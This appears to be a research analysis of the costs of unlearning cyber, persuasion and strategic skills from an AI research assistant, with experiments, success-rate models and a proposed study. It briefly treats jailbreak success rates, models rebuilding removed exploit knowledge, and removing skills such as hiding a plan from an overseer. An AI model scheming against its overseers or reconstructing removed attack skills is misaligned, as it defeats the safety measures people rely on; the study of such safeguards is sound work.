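Removing cyber skills from a model would hurt security defenders most. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Maintainers can then fix these flaws before attackers use them. A developer would therefore want to remove the model's ability to write exploits but keep its ability to find flaws. Yet writing exploits also has legitimate uses, because companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems.

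Anthropic draws a similar line with safeguards that block requests but leave the model's abilities intact. Those on Opus 5 let users search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where the search more often serves an attack. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic admitting that harmless requests sometimes trigger the safeguards on another model, Fable 5. A developer can respond by loosening a safeguard or exempting verified professionals, but neither option helps if the model has lost the skill.

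A vaccine researcher will probably ask her AI assistant to write software, even if she never asks it to defend a network. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings. For example, it might write a program for handling patient records that leaves the records open to theft. Researchers could test this by having the original and unlearned models write the same programs and checking both sets for security flaws.

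### Persuasion, explanation and argument

An assistant explaining why a vaccine trial failed has to judge what the reader already believes, choose relevant evidence and anticipate objections. Someone who wants to mislead the reader needs the same abilities, but chooses evidence for its effect, whether or not it gives a true picture. A forget set of persuasive writing would therefore contain much ordinary explanation. Unlearning it could make the assistant worse at writing grant applications and referee reports, or at arguing against a hypothesis its user favors.

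A developer could target unlearning more narrowly at manipulation, such as flattery, false urgency and claims tailored to a reader's fears. That would preserve more of the assistant's ability to explain, but it might get worse at noticing when a paper or press release uses the same tricks.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 are evidence about how much skill there is to remove, but not about the side effects of removing it. A version without safeguards remained well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own. Running a campaign takes planning and the use of online tools as well as persuasion, so a model could fail at it and still be very good at persuading one person.

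To measure how much unlearning weakens an AI research assistant, researchers could have the original and unlearned models explain the same findings to readers, then test what the readers understood. They could also ask both models for the strongest objection to a flawed study and have experts grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

### Strategic skill

There is little evidence on strategic skill, but researchers could measure the side effects of removing it much as Zhou and colleagues did for mathematics. They would need one set of tasks to test the skills they want to remove, such as hiding a plan from an overseer or outwitting an opponent in a negotiation. They would also need tasks to test the skills they want to keep, such as planning a series of experiments, dividing a budget among them and deciding when to abandon one.

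The developer would then compare the two drops in score at several strengths of unlearning. If the model lost a quarter of a point on planning experiments for each point lost on the unwanted tasks, removal might be worthwhile. If it lost more than a point, as Qwen3 did on the other MATH problems, unlearning would reduce the ability to plan experiments faster than the ability to scheme.

### Rebuilding a skill from harmless knowledge

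Even after a successful removal, a model may be able to work out what it lost from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts. A model that has forgotten every text about a particular attack might still know how programs store data in memory and copy input into it. It could then work out, without retraining, what happens when the input is too long for the space. Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry about chemistry, where a model that has lost one route to a harmful substance might find another that starts from different materials.

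This recombination problem leads developers to remove more. A developer who finds that the model has rebuilt the attack can add memory layout to the forget set, but programmers need that knowledge too. The next round of unlearning may have to remove something even more general. Barez and colleagues expect several such rounds, because people keep discovering new ways for a harmful capability to appear.

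Models rebuilding removed knowledge is probably a bigger problem for a frontier assistant than for the small models in most experiments. A small model can seldom derive a fact it has lost, while a research assistant is valuable because it can work out things nobody told it. If so, a removal that worked on a small model with few side effects might have to remove much more from a frontier one. This is an inference, since Barez and colleagues don't measure how often models rebuild what they lost.

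However, the developer may not have to remove everything a model could use to rebuild a skill, because rebuilding takes extra steps and each can fail. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps that must all succeed. A model that is 98 per cent reliable per step completes 67 per cent of attacks, and one that is 90 per cent reliable completes 12 per cent. A moderate loss of skill could therefore stop most long attacks without affecting general knowledge, unless the model can recover from mistakes or keep trying unnoticed. How much removal damages the model's other abilities depends heavily on whether the developer wants to eliminate the skill or only make it unreliable.

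### Several removals in a row

Unlearning in rounds has side effects of its own. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models forget TOFU's invented authors in five successive rounds, four authors at a time. The table shows the results for Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft. Utility combines several measures of how well the model handles material it should have kept, including general text.

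| Method | Before | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| ALKN | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

With NPO, the fifth removal lowered utility three times as much as the first, even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues reduced the learning rate as they went. The utility measure exaggerates the decline somewhat because it is a harmonic mean, which one very low component can pull down.

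Another experiment tested whether removing authors in sequence did harm in itself. In one version, each removal started from the model produced by the previous one. In the other, each started from the original model, with the training adjusted so that both versions forgot similar amounts. The successive removals did more damage, and the difference grew with each one. Removing all the authors together did far less damage than removing them in turn.

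Wuerkaixi and colleagues explain this by partial forgetting. The first removal makes the model forget some of the later targets too, so training on those targets at full strength overshoots. Gradient ascent is especially prone to this because it makes the largest updates on what the model has already forgotten. They prove for a simple logistic model that removing one dataset first makes gradient ascent move the weights further when it removes a related one.

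Unlearning targets interfere with each other more when they are related. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that unlearning a Harry Potter book did less damage after unlearning news articles than after unlearning another Harry Potter book. When they then went back to unlearning news articles, performance dropped sharply again with most methods.

If skills behave like these texts, which is an inference, a developer should remove persuasion and strategy together. Both involve predicting how other people will react, so removing one would probably weaken the other. Recombination makes this hard, because a developer can't remove a route that nobody has discovered yet. Each new route is also likely to be close to the previous ones, where successive removals do the most damage.

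Better methods can reduce the cumulative loss. ALKN, which Wuerkaixi and colleagues developed, trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted text, then subtracts most of the resulting change from the original weights. It also directs successive removals to different weights and uses a lower learning rate on weights that earlier removals changed. After all five removals, utility had fallen by 13 per cent with ALKN and by 65 per cent with NPO. Losses were larger when a Llama model with 7 billion parameters unlearned three Harry Potter novels, with its score for completing general text falling by 27 per cent with ALKN and to zero with NPO.

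## What the loss would cost a research assistant

A benchmark score doesn't show how many research projects an assistant would fail to finish after unlearning. The number depends on how the damage is distributed. If the assistant gets slightly worse at everything, every project suffers a little, but if it loses one field, the projects that need that field fail and the rest are unaffected. Two simple models illustrate the difference. Their numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how often an unlearned assistant fails at each step of a research project.

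### An even loss

Suppose removal raises the assistant's failure rate in every field from 2 to 3 per cent of steps. The share of 50-step projects it finishes, as in the earlier example, would then fall from 36 to 22 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the length of project that a model completes with a given probability. If $p$ is the chance of success at each step and $s$ is the chosen probability, the length in steps is

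$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The length that the assistant completes half the time is therefore 34 steps before removal and 23 steps after it.

The loss can also be measured in months of progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. The drop from 34 steps to 23 is about 0.59 of a halving, so it cancels about 2.4 months of progress (0.59 × 4). The delay would be slightly longer if progress is slower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, from the research organisation METR, which would give a delay of 2.5 months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 4.7 months for cyber tasks in February 2026, which would give 2.8, but two later models substantially exceeded that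 trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

If every new model went through the same removal and its failure rate rose by the same proportion, the assistant would stay 2.4 months behind.

The delay depends on the ratio between the two failure rates, so the same one-point increase delays a reliable assistant far more than an unreliable one. An increase from 10 per cent to 11 per cent causes a delay of about 0.6 months, while an increase from 0.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent causes a delay of 6.4 months. The alignment tax will therefore grow as models improve if unlearning adds a fixed number of failures, but the delay will stay the same if unlearning multiplies existing failures by a fixed factor. The published experiments don't show which is closer to what happens.

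### Whether failures come at a constant rate

The formula assumes that the assistant is equally likely to fail at every step and never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had the knowledge and the plan they needed, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

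The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns. A few extra mistakes early in a project might therefore lead to many more, and the calculation above would then understate the loss. But models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, and a frontier research assistant would probably be a model of that kind.

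The evidence on longer tasks conflicts. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results on 170 tasks reasonably well. A constant rate implies that the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR reported a larger gap, a factor of four to six, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis in which the failure rate appeared to fall during a task for every model.

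In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that such data can't show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that agents fail at 1 per cent of steps on half of all tasks and at 5 per cent on the other half. The average failure rate starts at 3 per cent. By step 50 most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving attempts is about 1.5 per cent, although no task has become easier.

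Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once and count how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For the five strongest models in the older of two METR datasets, the results are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer dataset, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Neither dataset can be used to verify the assumptions behind the analysis.

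Part of the illustration doesn't depend on who is right. Take a project that the original assistant finishes 36 per cent of the time. If removal multiplies the failure rate by the same factor throughout, the unlearned assistant finishes it 22 per cent of the time, whether failures cluster early or late. The delay in months does change. Write $D$ for the doubling time and $r$ for the factor by which removal multiplies the failure rate, about 1.5 here. The shape parameter $k$ is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if it falls during a project and above 1 if it rises. Then

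$$\text{delay} = \frac{D}{k}\,\log_2 r.$$

| Failure rate during a project | $k$ | Steps completed half the time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, as Ord now believes | 0.6 | 34 → 17 | 3.9 months |
| Constant | 1 | 34 → 23 | 2.4 months |
| Rises, close to Zhao's median for the strongest models in the newer data | 2 | 34 → 28 | 1.2 months |

The same damage could therefore mean a loss of about one to four months. All these figures depend on the invented increase from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, which matters at least as much as the shape.

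### A loss concentrated in one field

Suppose that removal leaves the assistant as reliable as before in most fields but wipes out its ability in one field that a tenth of projects need. Those projects fail, however strong the assistant is elsewhere. The others still succeed 36.4 per cent of the time, so the overall success rate is 0.9 × 36.4, or 32.8 per cent. A loss spread evenly across fields would produce the same overall rate if it raised the failure rate per step from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent.

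| Share of projects finished | Original | Even loss | One field lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that need the field | 36.4% | 32.8% | 0% |
| Other projects | 36.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| All projects | 36.4% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| All projects, with up to ten attempts each | 98.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |

The last row assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a successful one. If so, extra attempts nearly eliminate the evenly spread loss. About 17 days of progress would do the same, if task length doubles every four months and failures come at a constant rate. Neither helps with the lost field unless a later model can work out the missing knowledge for itself. In that case, the removal may no longer protect anyone from the dangerous knowledge either.

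Losing a narrow field could affect one project in ten because a single step that needs the missing knowledge can stop a whole project. If one step in 500 needed it, and such steps occurred at random, 9.5 per cent of 50-step projects would contain at least one. In practice these steps would cluster in laboratories that work in or near the lost field.

Real unlearning would probably cause both concentrated and even losses. The knowledge holes around virology are closer to the concentrated kind, and the rise in perplexity on unrelated Wikipedia subjects is closer to the even kind.

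### How researchers test research ability

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would require tests of research itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two common kinds for AI research. In the first, an AI does a narrow task that a program can score, such as reproducing a published result from its code and data. In the second, researchers submit AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. Peer review is a noisy measure, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

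Kirgis and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But the authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the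 same failings. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

AI companies report better results on smaller tasks. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic similarly reports that its Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to pursue.

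In the first model, every mistake makes the project fail, but a supervisor can catch some mistakes. An unlearned assistant with an even loss might then finish nearly as many projects as the original while taking up more of its supervisors' time. A test that counted only finished projects would miss most of the loss.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at budgeting their time, abandoning dead ends and judging whether a result was good enough. These abilities probably overlap with the planning skills that a developer would want to remove from an assistant that might scheme. If so, unlearning would make the assistant even worse at them. This is an inference, since the tested agents had not undergone unlearning.

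There seems to be no published test of an unlearned model on research tasks, though one could be easy to miss in such a fast-growing literature. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which is among the closest work, studies how to make models forget claims that later research has overturned. It examines the trade-off between forgetting those claims and keeping other scientific knowledge, but not the effect on doing research. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) tests hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge, but only with multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that open-ended formats need further validation.

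### Ways to lower the cost

The simplest remedy for missing knowledge is to let the assistant look it up. Suppose a project in the lost field needs ten lookups, each as likely to go wrong as any other step. The project then has 60 steps, and the assistant finishes 30 per cent of such projects instead of none. Its overall success rate rises from 32.8 per cent to 35.8 per cent, almost the original figure.

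That calculation is optimistic because, after RMU, the assistant may be unable to use what it finds. Retrieval also does little for a loss that is spread evenly. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the necessary knowledge in the prompt, and the models still failed as the task went on. If a developer removed a skill such as exploit writing, retrieving a manual may not replace it.

A model can also regain the dangerous knowledge from a library, but the developer can control access to a library in a way that isn't possible with knowledge stored in the weights. A laboratory could open the virology section for one project, log every search and close the section afterwards. Somebody would still have to separate dangerous papers from useful ones, which is the same problem that makes forget sets hard to draw up.

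Human experts could fill the gaps instead. Laboratories already supervise their agents, so having a virologist take over a few steps of a project would fit into existing practice. This works well if the missing steps are rare and easy to spot, and badly if the assistant writes a plausible but false answer and carries on. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' automated reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found most damaging, but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An assistant with a gap in its knowledge might be just as poor at deciding when to call for help.

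Expert time is also scarce. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If each agent needs more help after unlearning, the people supervising several at once will become the bottleneck sooner.

The remaining option is to keep the original model for approved users, as Li and colleagues suggested when they introduced RMU. This is very effective when the loss is concentrated in one field. If a laboratory can tell in advance which tenth of its projects need that field, it can send those to the original and use the unlearned version for everything else. It can't divide its projects this way when the loss is even, because every project would benefit from the original.

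If the developer distrusts the model itself, the laboratory could still run the original under tighter security, with no internet access and closer monitoring, and accept slower work on a tenth of its projects. OpenAI imposed similar restrictions in August 2026, when it required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent, and increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. Researchers evidently switched to less restricted models when they could, but the figures measure only computing power, not how much research was lost by switching.

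### Keeping only what is on a list

All these remedies start from a list of what to remove. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, turn the problem round. The developer lists only what the model should keep, and training removes everything else. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(x)\right],$$

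where $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. The first term looks like gradient ascent, but the model writes the text $x$ itself, so the developer doesn't need a forget set. Unlike ordinary gradient ascent, it also has a lower bound, which the model reaches when it treats every token as equally likely. The second term is ordinary training on the subjects to keep. After training, if the model's output for a prompt is close to uniform, the system replaces it with a fixed refusal.

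Sasaki and colleagues kept medical knowledge in one set of models and mathematical knowledge in another. The table shows the percentage results for the medical models. The last column gives the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Medical questions | GSM8K | MMLU | Jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.7 → 36.1 | 13.1 → 0.5 | 31.3 → 24.9 | 52.5 → 0.0 |
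| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.9 → 44.7 | 18.5 → 0.0 | 39.3 → 29.8 | 18.1 → 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.9 → 35.4 | 42.7 → 1.1 | 34.5 → 24.0 | 14.2 → 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 50.6 → 47.5 | 71.3 → 0.4 | 44.2 → 23.1 | 29.2 → 0.3 |

The models kept nearly all of their medical knowledge and answered very few harmful questions. But they could no longer do grade-school arithmetic, and three of the four fell to about chance on MMLU. A model like this could answer patients' questions but couldn't analyse the results of a vaccine trial. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method for specialised applications, not general-purpose assistants.

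A developer could try to cover broad science by adding more subjects to the list of what to keep, but research draws on connections between fields that nobody thinks to write down. An omission from this list leaves a gap in the model's scientific knowledge, rather than leaving a hazard in the model as an omission from an ordinary forget set would.

A longer list would probably weaken the protection too. Sasaki and colleagues found that harmful prompts produced activations far from those for medical prompts, which is why the training removed the ability to answer them so thoroughly. Questions about biology and health produced activations closer to the medical ones, and the models could still answer some of them. For the same reason, a question about making a virus more contagious might well remain answerable, and a model that kept programming might well still write exploits. The experiment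 doesn't settle either case, because its harmful prompts were general ones. The removal was also shallow, since further training on 400 ordinary examples raised the jailbreak success rate to about 40 per cent.

### The missing experiment

To measure the harm to research work directly, researchers would compare the original and unlearned versions of one strong model on the same research tasks. They would also need a control version that gets the same training on retained material but without the forgetting. In three of Sasaki and colleagues' four models, this training alone raised the medical score. If researchers compared the unlearned model only with the original, that improvement would hide some of the damage from unlearning.

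Researchers should compare unlearned versions that retain the same level of the targeted ability. For cyber skill, they could train with each method until the model succeeds at only, say, 10 per cent of a fixed set of exploit-writing tasks, including reworded ones. They should test removing cyber, persuasion and strategy skills separately and then together, since damage from several removals can accumulate.

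The research tasks would have to be hard enough to show a difference between the versions, but not so hard that both fail. Anthropic reports that models have saturated CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results, so a damaged assistant might still score close to 100 per cent. Shadow evaluations are too hard, because experts already reject the original model's papers. Tasks that take a person four to eight hours look more promising, especially if researchers also record every intervention and how long it took. Hiding from graders which version produced each result would remove one of the weaknesses of the shadow evaluations. Running every task with and without a library would show how much of the loss retrieval can recover.

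Each task should also be run several times, as Zhao's work suggests. Suppose the original model succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts at each task, and an unlearned version succeeds on 81 per cent overall. If the loss is spread evenly across tasks, the unlearned version will succeed twice in a row on the same task about 66 per cent of the time. If it always fails at a tenth of the tasks and is unharmed on the rest, it will do so about 73 per cent of the time. Repeated runs could therefore reveal a concentrated loss even in a field that nobody had scored separately.

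Scoring by field makes the experiment far cheaper. In the second illustration, overall success fell from 36.4 per cent to 32.8. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 2,700 independent projects for each version. Within the lost field, 20 for each version would be enough, because the original would finish about seven and the unlearned version none. At the $3,000 model budget per project that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the total would be about $16 million for the overall comparison and $120,000 for the lost field alone.
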